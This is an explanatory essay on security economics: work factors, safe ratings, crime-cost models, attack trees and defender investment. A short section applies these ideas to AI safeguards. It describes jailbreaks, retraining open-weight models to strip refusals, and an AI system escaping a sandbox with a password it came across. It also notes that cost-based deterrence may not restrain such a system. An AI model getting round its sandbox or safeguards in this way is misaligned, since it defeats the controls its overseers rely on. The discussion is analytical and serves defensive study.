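# Security economics: raising the attacker's cost instead of seeking perfect defenses

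## What does it mean to defend a system by raising the attacker's cost?

Security engineers protect things that other people want to steal, read, alter or break, such as cash in a safe, records in a database and, more recently, the behavior of AI models. They can judge a defense by whether anyone could ever defeat it, or by what defeating it would cost and whether the people likely to try could afford that. Hardly any defense passes the first test, so much of practical security relies on the second.

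In a 1975 tutorial on protecting information in computers, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder used the example of a four-letter password. With 26 choices for each letter, there are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible passwords. If an attacker (any person or system that tries to defeat a defense) has to type each guess at a terminal, trying them all takes about 26 days at, say, five seconds a guess with no sleep. Saltzer and Schroeder allowed that one might consider the password adequate against such an attacker. But an attacker with a large computer that tries a million passwords per second would get through the list in under half a second. Whether four letters are enough therefore depends on the attacker's resources.

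The cost of defeating a defense, in money, time or computation, is its work factor. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice was to compare the work factor with the resources of a potential attacker. (What the attacker stands to gain matters too, and sets the break-even point at which an attack stops being worth its cost.)

Others had reasoned this way before them. Paul Baran's *On Distributed Communications* (1964), written for RAND, an American research institute, described the security of a proposed military data network. Military practice was to trust everyone who had a clearance and no one else. Baran assumed that some of the cleared people would be spies, and set out to raise "the price of espied information to an excessive level". Rein Turn's *Privacy and Security in Personal Information Databank Systems* (1974), also written for RAND, proposed a game-theoretic framework for protecting databanks,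 whose variables were the value of the information and the cost and effectiveness of the protection.

### The precedent of safes

Saltzer and Schroeder took the work factor from physical security, where safes are the clearest example. Matt Blaze explains in *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (2004) that nobody in the safe trade expects a safe to be impenetrable. Safes differ in how long they should take to break into, what tools the attacker needs and how much evidence the break-in leaves.

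American burglary ratings classify safes by the tools they resist and for how many minutes. The classes in the Underwriters Laboratories (UL) standard, ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005), run from TL-15 up to TXTL-60X6. TL means the safe resists tools such as drills, punches and hammers, TR adds cutting torches, and TX adds explosives. The number is the time in minutes, and X6 means the testers attacked the body of the safe as well as its door.

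The fifteen-minute test heavily favors the attacker. According to Safe and Vault Store's *Burglary Ratings*, a retailer's guide, a two-person crew works from the manufacturer's blueprints and may take the safe apart beforehand to see how it works. The clock runs only while a tool is on the safe. By comparison, the retailer's own technicians often need between one and eight hours to open a customer's safe. For gun safes, UL varies the attacker as well as the time. UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification* describes a lowest level of five minutes against one technician with common hand tools, and a higher one of ten minutes against two technicians with carbide drills.

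Buyers then match the rating to the contents. In the US military, DoD Lock Program's *Handy Matrix for Material Storage Requirements for Classified Information and AA&E* lists a TL-15 safe for sums between $7,500 and $50,000 and a TL-30 safe for anything larger, with a few permitted alternatives. Safe and Vault Store's guidelines, which draw on conversations with insurers, recommend a TL-15 safe for up to $100,000 without a burglar alarm and up to $200,000 with one. An alarm shortens the time a burglar can expect to work undisturbed, which makes the delay from the same safe much more useful.

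A single container can also have several work factors. The US government's Class 5 filing cabinets resist forced entry for 10 man-minutes, covert entry for 30 man-minutes and surreptitious entry for 20 man-hours, according to DoD Lock Program's *Security Filing Cabinets*. In Blaze's account of these terms, a forced entry leaves obvious damage, a covert one leaves traces that only an expert inspection might find, and a surreptitious one leaves no trace. A thief who doesn't mind damaging the cabinet therefore needs ten minutes, while a spy who doesn't want the owner to know the plans inside were seen needs 20 hours. *Physical security controls for non-practitioners*, in the 2002 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, similarly requires safes for the most tightly controlled drugs to resist force for 10 man-minutes and manipulation of the lock for 20 man-hours.

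Blaze treats these ratings as guidelines, useful mainly for comparing one safe with another. They are not lower bounds on an attacker's time, because someone may invent a better tool. They are not much use as upper bounds either, because burglars rarely work in laboratory conditions. A container with a forced-entry rating of zero minutes may still take an hour or more to open in the field.

The combination lock on a safe door can take far fewer trials to open than it has combinations. A lock with three wheels and 66 distinguishable positions on each has 66³ = 287,496 combinations, too many to try by hand, although a motorized dialer can search most three-number locks overnight or over a weekend. Inside the lock, a metal bar rests on the edges of the wheels and drops to release the bolt only when a notch in each wheel lines up beneath it. No factory makes three wheels of exactly the same size,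 so the bar usually rests on the largest, and an attacker can tell from small differences in the feel of the dial when that wheel's notch is under the bar. The attacker can therefore find one number, leave that wheel in place and go on to the next. For *N* wheels with *M* positions each, Blaze puts the maximum in the simplest and most common case at *MN* + *N*(*N* − 1) − 1 trials instead of *M*^*N*, which is 203 for this lock. Opening a lock this way usually takes 30 to 60 minutes and leaves little or no evidence. The great majority of commercial safes have locks of this general class, though some individual locks are too precisely made for the method to work.

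Calculating the lock's work factor from its number of combinations would have overestimated it by a factor of more than a thousand. The work factor of a whole system is that of the easiest way in, which security engineers call the weakest link.

### Why the idea fits computers badly

Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial lists eight design principles for secure computers. It treats the work factor separately, as an idea from physical security that applies only imperfectly to computer systems.

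Their reason was that the cost of defeating many computer protections can't be calculated directly. A password comes from a list of known length, so one can calculate the cost of trying the whole list. But an operating system may instead check, before it opens a file, whether the user is on the list of people allowed to read it. If that check works as intended, defeating it by systematic attack may be logically impossible. The attacker then has to use indirect strategies, such as waiting for the hardware to fail by accident or searching for a mistake in the programmers' implementation of the check. The search might take an afternoon or ten years, and Saltzer and Schroeder thought reliable estimates very difficult to make. The attack still has a cost, but the defender can't work it out in advance and so can't compare it with the attacker's resources.

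Saltzer and Schroeder described the objective of a secure system as preventing every unauthorized use of information, but they also explained that nobody could easily tell whether a system had met it, because the requirement is negative. Running a program is enough to confirm that it prints a payroll, but confirming that no one can read the payroll without permission means showing that the designers anticipated every possible threat. Everyday use does little to reveal flaws, because ordinary users don't look for ways to get unauthorized access.

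By 1975, testers had tried to penetrate a number of large general-purpose systems, and in every case they had written programs that could read information they had no right to see. Even systems designed with security as an important objective had such flaws, and no complete method existed for building a large system without them. Saltzer and Schroeder added that a logically unbeatable mechanism may give people false confidence in everything around it. Their eight principles are therefore meant only to make flaws fewer and less serious. The principle of least privilege, for example, gives each program and user only the access the job requires, which limits the damage an error can do.

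An unknown flaw prevents a defender from verifying that a system is unbreakable and from calculating what breaking it would cost. The cost standard still has the practical advantage of giving credit for partial progress, since fixing an easy flaw usually makes the attacker's job harder even if others remain. A defender can also borrow the safe testers' method and use a red team, a group of people hired or invited to attack a system in order to test it. The time they need is evidence about the work factor, subject to Blaze's caveat that the next attacker may know a trick the red team did not.

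Most analysts and developers have since come to accept the work factor, according to Smith's (2012) review of the 1975 principles. It is the usual argument for longer passwords and encryption keys, and decades of experience with other kinds of flaw have let people apply it more widely than Saltzer and Schroeder expected. Yet it is missing from the list of principles in the 2009 textbook by Saltzer and Frans Kaashoek. Smith also notes that work factors for different attacks are often hard to compare. Guessing an encryption key and scanning a network for a vulnerable server are both searches by trial and error, but knowing the effort one takes is little help in predicting the effort for the other. That makes it hard to identify the weakest link, let alone estimate the cost of attacking it. In 2004, Blaze thought information security had no measurements close to those of the safe trade.

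### Who pays for the defense

Around 2001, a group of computer scientists and economists also began to ask who pays for a defense and who suffers when it fails. *Security Economics* (Anderson, 2012), a memoir of the field's early years, dates Ross Anderson's part in it to a dinner with the economist Hal Varian in May 2000. Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, had studied fraud at cash machines and could not understand why American banks spent less on security than British ones while bearing more of the liability for fraud. Varian recognized this as moral hazard, which is carelessness among people whom others protect from loss. British liability rules shielded the banks, so they grew careless, and widespread fraud followed.

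Anderson presented the argument at a symposium on operating systems in October 2001, and again that December to about 17 listeners at a security conference. In June 2002 he and Varian held the first Workshop on the Economics of Information Security in Berkeley. According to Anderson, scattered observations turned into a discipline there.

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) made the founding claim of security economics, that insecurity is "at least as much due to perverse incentives" as to missing technology. Its best-known example was Windows. To beat rival platforms, Microsoft had to win over software developers at least as much as end users, and Anderson argued that this explained the product's insecurity more than careless engineering did. The paper also made a statistical argument that attackers can strike anywhere while defenders must guard everything. *Economics of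 Information Security* (Anderson and Schneier, 2005) gave the example of hospital record systems, which had comprehensive billing features for the administrators who specified them but weaker privacy protection for patients, who had no part in specifying them.

Examples like these show that better technology is not always enough, but they do not establish "at least as much", which nobody can easily measure. Anderson's *Economics and Security Resource Page*, a guide to the field's literature, reports that banks in countries with strong customer rights suffered less cash-machine fraud because they could not dismiss complaints. It also describes a study by Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker in which hospitals that adopted encryption went on to have more data breaches. Anderson argues that the software made staff careless. This explanation is less certain than the finding, because hospitals that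 buy encryption may differ from the rest in other ways.

Defenders partly determine the work factor, and they do so with their own losses in mind. A bank that can pass fraud losses on to its customers has little reason to make fraud expensive, even when it could do so cheaply. Companies that sell access to AI models may be in a similar position, since they pay for the protections while much of the harm from misuse would fall on other people.

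### Two kinds of attacker on AI systems

In AI, a safeguard is a measure meant to stop people from misusing a system or to stop the system itself from taking forbidden actions. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, add filters that check a model's inputs and outputs, and run models inside sandboxes, which are computing environments with limited access to anything outside. Either a person or the model itself might try to defeat these measures.

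The familiar attacker is the misuser, a person who tries to make an AI system help with something its safeguards forbid, such as building a weapon. A misuser is often a customer with an account, which fits Saltzer and Schroeder's remark that the biggest complication in a shared computer is that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. The misuser's usual tool is a jailbreak, an input that makes a model comply with a request its safeguards should block. Looking for a jailbreak is much closer to searching for a programmer's mistake, as in the 1975 caveat, than to guessing a password, because the misuser may try one phrasing after another but has no list of known length to work through. The attacker's cost is therefore hard to calculate in advance.

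Misuse is much easier with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. Misusers who run their own copy can keep trying for as long as they like, with no company to detect the attempts or close their account. They can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the work factor then depends on the price of computing and on the skill and data the retraining takes.

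The other possible attacker is the AI system. Circumvention means an AI system getting around a restriction, as when a model that is supposed to stay inside a sandbox uses a password it has come across to reach something outside. The nearest precedent is Baran's spy, who already has a clearance and works inside the network. Baran's remedy was to raise the price of stolen information, which works on people because they have limited money and time and usually some fear of being caught. It is far less clear what would count as a price for an AI system, or whether a higher one would deter it, so an argument for safeguards that only raise misusers' costs may not apply to circumvention.

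## When is an attack not worth its cost?

A profit-seeking attacker makes much the same calculation as anyone considering a risky job. The attack has some probability *p* of success and brings in a gain *G* if it works, so its average gain is *pG*. The attacker pays the cost *C* either way. Punishment follows with some probability *q* and costs the attacker a penalty *F*, which adds *qF* to the average bill. The attack is worth making only if

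*pG* > *C* + *qF*

The break-even point is the value of *C* at which the two sides are equal. A defense that raises the work factor above this point makes the attack unprofitable.

This is a version of the economist Gary Becker's model of crime, from a 1968 essay later reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). In Becker's account, people commit an offense if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. *C* therefore includes the wages an attacker gives up, so better legal jobs reduce crime just as better locks do. Becker's formula treats the proceeds as certain and only the conviction as uncertain. Attacks on computers often fail, so the condition above also needs *p*.

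Suppose an intruder has a 20% chance of stealing data worth $50,000, spends $6,000 on the attempt and faces a 5% chance of a $40,000 penalty. The average gain is $10,000 and the average cost is $8,000, which leaves an average profit of $2,000. The table shows how much each term would have to change to wipe out this profit if the others stayed the same.

| Term | Starting value | Value at break-even |
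|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, *p* | 20% | 16% |
| Gain, *G* | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Cost, *C* | $6,000 | $8,000 |
| Chance of punishment, *q* | 5% | 10% |
| Penalty, *F* | $40,000 | $80,000 |

Cutting the chance of success by a fifth is enough to stop the attack from being profitable, while the penalty would have to double to do the same. Raising the penalty has little effect here because punishment is unlikely. If the police caught only one such intruder in a thousand, the penalty would have to reach $4 million before the attack stopped being profitable.

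Doubling the chance of punishment raises the expected penalty as much as doubling the penalty itself, but Becker pointed out that people may respond to the two differently. A higher chance of punishment deters offenders who like risk more than a harsher penalty does, and the reverse is true for offenders who dislike risk. People with judicial experience commonly held that the chance of punishment matters more, and early estimates for seven US felonies usually supported this view. In Becker's model, this implies that offenders on balance like risk.

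Failed attacks can also lead to punishment. *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, by Buldas, Laud and colleagues, gives the example of an attack that costs $14,000 and has a 10% chance of winning $150,000. Before penalties, the attacker makes $1,000 on average. But the expected penalties are $2,000 after a success and $1,000 after a failure, or $1,100 on average, so the attacker can expect to lose $100.

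Leaving punishment aside, the model in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) implies that attacking stops paying once the defender blocks more than a share 1 − *C*/*G* of attempts, where *C* is the cost of an attack and *G* is the gain from a successful one. If an attack costs a tenth of what it brings in, blocking a little over 90% is enough. If it costs a thousandth, the defender has to block more than 99.9%. As the cost approaches zero, the defense has to be nearly perfect to make attacking unprofitable.

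### Fixed and marginal costs

Attackers usually pay part of *C* only once. This fixed cost, *K*, covers finding a flaw and writing the code that exploits it. The marginal cost, *c*, is what each further target adds, such as sending a message or negotiating a ransom. For an attacker who spreads the fixed cost over *n* targets, the condition for each target becomes

*pG* > *K*/*n* + *c* + *qF*

Suppose an exploit costs $100,000 to develop and 5 cents to send to each target. It works on one target in a thousand, earns $300 when it does, and adds 5 cents per target in expected penalties. Against one target, the attacker spends about $100,000 for an expected gain of 30 cents. Against a million, the development cost falls to 10 cents per target and the total cost to 20 cents, so the attacker expects a profit of $100,000. The attack breaks even at 500,000 targets.

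Raising the attacker's fixed cost has a different effect from raising the marginal cost. In this example, doubling the fixed cost raises the break-even point from half a million targets to a million, which may not be hard to reach on the internet. Adding 20 cents to the marginal cost makes the attack unprofitable at any scale.

Commercial software has the same cost structure. Anderson and Moore note in *Information Security Economics* that the first copy of a program may cost millions while later copies are almost free. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) use a simple version of the formula to explain why criminals have mostly left obscure software alone. In their version, an attack's value is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing the exploit. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is probably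 cheaper to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. Obscure programs were therefore often not worth attacking even though they were easy to break into.

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can lower both costs. They can reduce *K* by looking for easy flaws in thousands of minor programs, and *c* by reading each victim's files to find the most damaging material for blackmail. In one test, Carlini and colleagues searched half a million emails from the energy company Enron for passwords. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 for $1.50, while a language model found over 600, with fewer false alarms, for $60 to $100. At those prices, the model was the better choice only if a password was worth more than about 40 cents.

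*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype in which a language model conducts an extortion attack from start to finish for about $0.70 a run. Ignoring other costs, an attack at that price is profitable even if it works once in a thousand tries, as long as the average ransom exceeds $700. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that unreliable AI agents can be profitable attackers because they can make so many attempts. But attackers also have costs beyond running a model. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that turning a suspected flaw into a dependable exploit takes much more work, so finding suspected flaws cheaply doesn't make exploits equally cheap.

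### Finding targets worth attacking

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argues in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that there are too few attackers for most internet users to have a persistent one of their own. With two billion users and even two million criminals, users outnumber attackers a thousand to one. Most users neglect basic precautions and come to no regular harm. Security textbooks often begin with one attacker and one defender and conclude that the defender has to block every attack, but Herley argues that this model can't describe the internet.

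Part of the explanation is that few attacks scale. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to its cost, as with spam or a computer worm. Anything that takes effort for each target is non-scalable. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing a bank password from the name of the customer's dog. The guess may open an occasional account, but learning the names of a million customers' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

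A non-scalable attacker has to choose targets, and the profitable ones don't look very different from the rest. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, calls a target viable if attacking it yields a profit, and defines density as the viable share of the population. Attacking everyone is profitable only if the density exceeds the cost of an attack divided by the gross gain from a viable target. This is the condition *pG* > *C* again, with density as the probability of success. If 1% of people are viable, each success has to bring in more than 100 times the cost of an attack.

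Attackers can do better by attacking only the people who look promising, although they will miss some viable targets. In Herley's worked example, attacking a viable target yields a net gain of nine times the cost of an attack, and an attacker shown one viable and one non-viable person picks the viable one 90% of the time. The results below are for a population of 100,000 and an attack that costs $10.

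| | 10% viable | 1% viable |
|---|---|---|
| Viable people | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of them worth attacking | 81.8% | 34% |
| Successful attacks | 8,180 | 340 |
| Wasted attacks | about 16,400 | about 1,300 |
| Profit | about $572,000 | about $18,000 |

The density of viable people falls tenfold, the number of victims about 24-fold and the profit about 32-fold. There are fewer viable people, and each person who looks promising is more likely to be a waste of effort. The attacker therefore has to be choosier and passes over most of the viable people who remain. Herley calculates that at very low densities, a further tenfold fall can cut the number of victims by a factor of a thousand.

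Those exact ratios come from assumed bell curves, not from criminals' records. The general result depends less on that assumption, because the number of victims falls faster than the density of viable targets for any attacker who has to choose by imperfect signs. Choosing better is also hard when viable targets are rare, because the attacker needs many examples to learn what they look like and can find those examples only by attacking.

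Herley explains the scam emails in the title this way. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but every reply leads to hours of correspondence. An implausible story about a Nigerian fortune drives away nearly everyone who would have realized later that it was a scam, so the scammer spends those hours on the most gullible people.

The gain from an attack is often smaller than it looks. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves need accomplices to forward the money by irreversible means, and each accomplice can make only one or two transfers. Thieves are therefore limited more by how many accomplices they can recruit than by how many passwords they can steal. Herley cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers responsible for a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners just $2.7 million.

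Defenders can make real targets harder to find. Herley suggests creating phantom targets, such as fake bank accounts, which waste attackers' effort and lower the density of real targets. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) proposes judging decoys by the attacker's cost relative to the defender's, and reports a design that costs the defender about 63% less per session than having a language model play the whole decoy.

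Cheap AI labor weakens this protection. If a model could conduct an attack for 10 cents that used to take $10 of a person's time, and a success still brought in $100, attacking everyone would be profitable at any density above 0.1%, instead of 10%.

### The cheapest way in

Once an attacker has picked a target, the relevant *C* is the cost of the cheapest way to attack it. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) describes a method for finding this cost. The attacker's goal goes at the top of a diagram, with the ways of reaching it below and the steps of each way below those. The cost is that of the cheapest branch when any one branch is enough, and the sum of the steps when the attacker needs all of them.

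Here is a small attack tree for opening a safe. The costs of bribery and threats follow Schneier's example, and the others are invented to complete it.

| Way to open the safe | Steps needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bribery | Bribe the person who knows the combination | $20,000 |
| Threats | Hire people to threaten that person | $60,000 |
| Eavesdropping | Plant a microphone ($25,000) and get the person to say the combination aloud ($50,000) | $75,000 |
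| Picking | Pick the lock | $90,000 |

The cheapest way into the safe is a $20,000 bribe for the combination, so the safe's work factor is $20,000. Replacing the lock with one that costs $500,000 to pick changes nothing, because the attacker would still use bribery. Paying the person who knows the combination a higher salary might raise the necessary bribe to $80,000. The work factor would then rise only to $60,000, because threats would become the cheapest way in. An attacker's move to an easier method or target after a defense improves is called displacement. Because of displacement, strengthening the weakest link raises the work factor only to the cost of attacking the next weakest.

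Schneier applied the method to PGP, a program for encrypting email, whose users worried about whether to use a 1,024-bit or a 2,048-bit key. In 1999 the choice hardly mattered, because recording the victim's keystrokes was much easier than breaking either key.

The cheapest branch differs between attackers. An attacker who won't deal with the person has to pick the lock, so a better lock does raise that attacker's cost. A tree also includes only the attacks that someone thought of.

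Attackers who want to make money look for the most profitable attack, which may not be the cheapest. Buldas and colleagues describe a company whose competitor might steal its unreleased software. They adapted the example from a real analysis and changed all the numbers. Hacking the network costs $11,000 but has only a 0.27% chance of success. A burglary costs $101,000 and has a 45% chance. With $6 million to gain, the burglary is far more profitable. Even after the cost and risk of turning the stolen code into a product, the whole scheme makes an average of $319,000.

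The company can buy one of two security packages. The first costs $2 million and halves a burglar's chance of getting in, which turns the competitor's profit into a loss of $896,000. The second costs $1 million and doubles the expected penalties for stealing the code, which still leaves the competitor $219,000 ahead. By this method the cheaper package is worthless, because the competitor attacks anyway. That conclusion depends on having a single attacker with known costs. Against many attackers with different costs, a measure that cuts the profit from an attack by $100,000 would deter those who had expected to make less than that.

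### How much should the defender spend?

Defenders have a break-even calculation of their own. In the model of Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, *L* is the loss from a breach multiplied by the probability that someone attempts one. The vulnerability *v* is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the company spends nothing more on security, so the expected loss is *vL*. Spending *z* dollars reduces the vulnerability to *S*(*z*, *v*). The company chooses *z* to maximize

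[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*

which means it keeps spending until another dollar would save less than a dollar of expected loss.

Suppose *L* is $1 million and *v* is 40%, for an expected loss of $400,000, and that spending *z* dollars reduces the vulnerability to *v*/(1 + *z*/100,000). The first $100,000 halves the vulnerability and saves $200,000. A second $100,000 would save only about $67,000 more. The best amount to spend is $100,000, a quarter of the expected loss, and the company accepts the remaining 20% chance that an attempt succeeds.

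Gordon and Loeb found that for two broad families of the function *S*, the best spending never exceeds 1/*e* (about 37%) of the expected loss, and is usually well below that. The families are *v*/(*αz* + 1)^*β* and *v*^(*αz* + 1), where *α* and *β* describe how productive the spending is. In the second family, extremely vulnerable information may not be worth protecting, because making it even moderately safe costs too much.

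The model's general assumptions are fairly mild. Perfectly safe information stays safe, and spending nothing leaves the risk unchanged. Each additional dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, and no finite sum eliminates it. Willemson (2006) showed in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that these assumptions alone do not imply the 37% limit, settling an open question.

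Willemson considered threats that a company can eliminate completely for a fixed price *b*, with the remaining vulnerability given by *v*(1 − *z*/*b*)^*k*. For values of *k* just above 2, the best spending is close to 50% of the expected loss, and a small change to the curve makes the example satisfy all of the original assumptions. If a technical smoothness requirement is also dropped, *k* can approach 1 and the best spending approaches 100% of the expected loss, because each dollar removes nearly as much risk as the one before and there is little reason to stop halfway. Kjell Hausken had found counterexamples earlier, but they departed further from the original model.

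The 37% figure therefore comes from two convenient families of curves. Willemson saw no reason to think that either describes how security spending works in practice, and later argued in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that the original assumptions also lack a necessary condition on how remaining vulnerability depends on initial vulnerability.

Two other limits matter more for AI safeguards. First, *L* counts only the company's own losses. If customers bore three-quarters of the loss in the example above, *L* would fall to $250,000 and the company's best choice would be to spend nothing. Second, Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national or public assets because they assume a decision-maker who cares only about average outcomes. Few people would treat a possible catastrophe that way.

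The model also leaves out deterrence. Gordon and Loeb hold the probability of an attempt fixed, so their attacker tries just as often after the company improves its defenses. Real attackers may give up, go elsewhere or try harder. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a strategic attacker and finds that the defender should generally spend substantially more than Gordon and Loeb recommend. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), both sides invest in AI, and the attacker's AI works partly by eroding the defender's. When the defender invests more, the attacker has more to erode and therefore more reason to invest.

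### What deterrence by cost assumes

A high cost deters only attackers who weigh costs. They don't have to calculate carefully, as long as they attack less when attacking gets more expensive. Becker explicitly denied assuming perfect knowledge or lightning-fast calculation. Criminals after money mostly fit this description. Carlini and colleagues limit their analysis to them, but note that other people have attacked computers out of curiosity, for ideological reasons or on behalf of a government. Buldas and colleagues concede that terrorism fits their model badly.

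The gain also has to be bounded, and the cost has to be more than zero. Herley points out that if either condition fails, the break-even inequality doesn't rule out any attacks, and the defender has to block them all. The first condition holds for thieves, because nobody can steal an infinite amount of money. It is less clear whether it holds for someone who would give up everything to cause a particular harm. The gain is what the attack is worth to the attacker, which may have little to do with the damage it does to others.

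Finally, attackers have to know what an attack will cost before they commit to it. A defense that is stronger than it looks may stop an attack, but it won't discourage anyone from trying. Sometimes the cost is public, as with the burglary ratings of safes. Anderson and Moore mention banking standards that set a minimum cost for compromising a payment terminal. More often, attackers have to find out by trial and error. Herley describes an attacker who overestimates the density of viable targets tenfold, the gain fivefold, and also the ability to tell good targets from bad. This attacker earns almost 7,000 times less than expected, but learns this only after attacking people. Even an attacker with correct estimates may quit too early or too late. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of success at $20 a try, a $10,000 budget runs out before the first success about 60% of the time, and the attacker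 can't easily tell whether the plan was bad or just unlucky.

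## Is attack cheaper than defense?

According to a common saying in computer security, an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. This describes the search for flaws in a large program fairly well, but it is much less accurate about what an attacker has to do after getting in. If it were always true, raising the attacker's cost would be a poor strategy, because the defender would have to pay to close every way into a system, while the attacker would only have to find one left open.

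### The search for flaws

Anderson illustrated the problem with a numerical example in the 2001 paper that founded security economics. Suppose a product such as Windows 2000 has 1,000,000 bugs, and a tester would need 1,000,000,000 hours on average to find any given one. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer to get a list of informers in Belfast. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian works for the army and has to learn of the bugs before Paddy does. He has the source code, dozens of PhDs and an agreement to share information with allied governments, which together give him the benefit of 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

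Together, the million bugs turn up at a rate of one per 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds about one a year. Brian has 10,000 times as many hours and finds about 10,000. That is only 1% of the bugs, and Brian can't tell which one Paddy has found, so the chance that he has found the same one is about 1%. (The published figures are 100,000 bugs and 10%, which are ten times too high for the hours Brian has. Correcting them makes the argument stronger.)

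More time doesn't help Brian much. After *t* hours of testing, his chance of having found a particular bug is 1 − *e*^(−*t*/1,000,000,000). After ten years that chance is only 9.5%, and Paddy has found about ten bugs. Brian would need 69 years for a 50% chance of finding a given bug, and 230 years for a 90% chance. Anderson concluded that an attacker with very moderate resources can break anything large and complex.

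This result depends on the assumption that the product has a huge number of bugs, all equally well hidden, so that different testers find different ones. The table shows what happens with fewer bugs. Each bug gets easier to find as the number falls, so that Paddy still finds about one a year. Brian still does 10,000 times as much testing as Paddy.

| Bugs in the product | Chance that Brian knows Paddy's bug after a year |
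|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.995% |

With a thousand bugs, Brian finds nearly all of them, and Paddy has almost no chance of finding one that Brian misses. Brian also does better if some bugs are easier to find than others, because both testers then tend to find the easy ones, and Brian usually finds them first.

Anderson considered how a defender might overcome this disadvantage. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, Paddy needs 100,000 hours to find a useful one, so he has to recruit 100 volunteers or trade information with other attackers. But Brian still knows only 1% of the useful bugs. A fix that removes many bugs at once is more promising. If half of the security-critical bugs involve writing past the end of a block of memory, a new compiler (the tool that turns source code into a runnable program) might eliminate them all. Designers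 could also make the security-critical part of the system so small that testers can find every bug in it. Anderson doubted that this would happen soon, because it would make applications harder to write and so make the platform less attractive to developers.

Whoever finds a bug may also prefer to keep it secret. Anderson imagines a US intelligence chief who learns of a new way to break into Windows. Telling Microsoft would protect 250 million Americans, while keeping quiet would let the agency spy on 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. The agency would get credit for its own successful operations, but would probably never hear about foreign operations against Americans. Some of the testing that could have helped Brian therefore helps attackers.

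### What happens after the break-in

A bug is rarely enough to complete an attack. Paddy still has to get from the first computer he enters to the one with the list, copy the list and leave before anyone stops him. The "only once" saying leaves out these steps, which is one reason Gaynor, a software security engineer, calls it *The worst truism in information security* (2018). Gaynor also objects that, by the saying's logic, any improvement short of perfection counts for nothing.

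Gaynor prefers the break-even standard, under which a measure can be valuable even if it removes no bugs. An attacker who takes over a sandboxed program needs a second flaw to get out of the sandbox. Scrambling stored passwords makes a stolen database worth less.

Monitoring reduces the attacker's advantage most directly. Attackers in a monitored system have to avoid every mistake, since one alert may be enough to expose them. They can be stealthier, but that takes more time and skill.

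Even poor monitoring can stop most attacks that require many steps. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organization, tests AI models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. If a security team had a 10% chance of noticing each step of such an attack, and could stop the attacker whenever it noticed one, the attacker's chance of finishing would be 0.9³², or 3.4%. The team would therefore stop about 97% of attacks. With a 5% chance per step, it would stop 81%.

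This calculation assumes that each step is a separate chance of detection. If the attacker has a technique that the monitoring doesn't detect, 32 steps may be no riskier than one. The calculation also assumes that somebody acts on the alert in time. An attacker who can start again after each failure will eventually succeed, after an average of 29 attempts if each has a 3.4% chance of success, unless the defenders learn from the failures.

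Gaynor warns that defenders can easily overestimate their ability to detect attacks, or plan for amateurs and then face the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Developers also tend to overestimate how hard their protections are to bypass, so Gaynor recommends measuring that difficulty with red teams.

### Letting attacks reveal the weakest link

A defender who notices and survives an attack learns where the system was weak. Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore built a model around this in *The Iterated Weakest Link* (2009). The defender knows several possible attacks but is uncertain which is cheapest. In each round, the attacker uses the weakest link if that is profitable. The defender then fixes that link and the attacker moves on to the next weakest, until no profitable one is left. The defender must decide how many links to fix in advance and how many to leave until someone attacks them.

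In a simplified example with invented numbers, a company has ten possible weaknesses, each of which would cost $100,000 to fix. Only three are cheap enough for attackers to bother with, but the company doesn't know which three. Fixing all ten in advance costs $1 million. If each breach costs $150,000, waiting for the three attacks and fixing each weakness afterward costs 3 × ($150,000 + $100,000) = $750,000. Waiting therefore saves the company $250,000, even though effective defenses are available. If it knew which three weaknesses mattered, it would fix them at once for $300,000 and have no breaches.

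More generally, suppose that *m* of *n* possible weaknesses are worth attacking, each costs *b* to fix, and each breach costs *L*. Waiting is then cheaper than fixing everything in advance if

*L* < *b*(*n* − *m*)/*m*

which comes to about $233,000 in the example. Waiting is most attractive when few of the possible weaknesses are real, because the company then avoids many unnecessary fixes.

The same reasoning shows when waiting is a bad strategy, most clearly when the loss would be very large or irreversible. The British Army could repair the flaw that Paddy used, but it could not make the informers' names secret again. Waiting also requires the defender to notice the attack, so it works badly against a spy who copies files and leaves no trace.

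Waiting is more expensive if the company in the example is slow to fix weaknesses. If attackers use each weakness twice before it is fixed, waiting costs $1.2 million instead of $750,000. Late fixes may also cost more than early ones, for instance when a company has to change a product that customers already use. If late fixes cost twice as much and attackers use each weakness only once, waiting costs $1.05 million, slightly more than fixing everything in advance.

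### What AI agents have done to the cost of attacks

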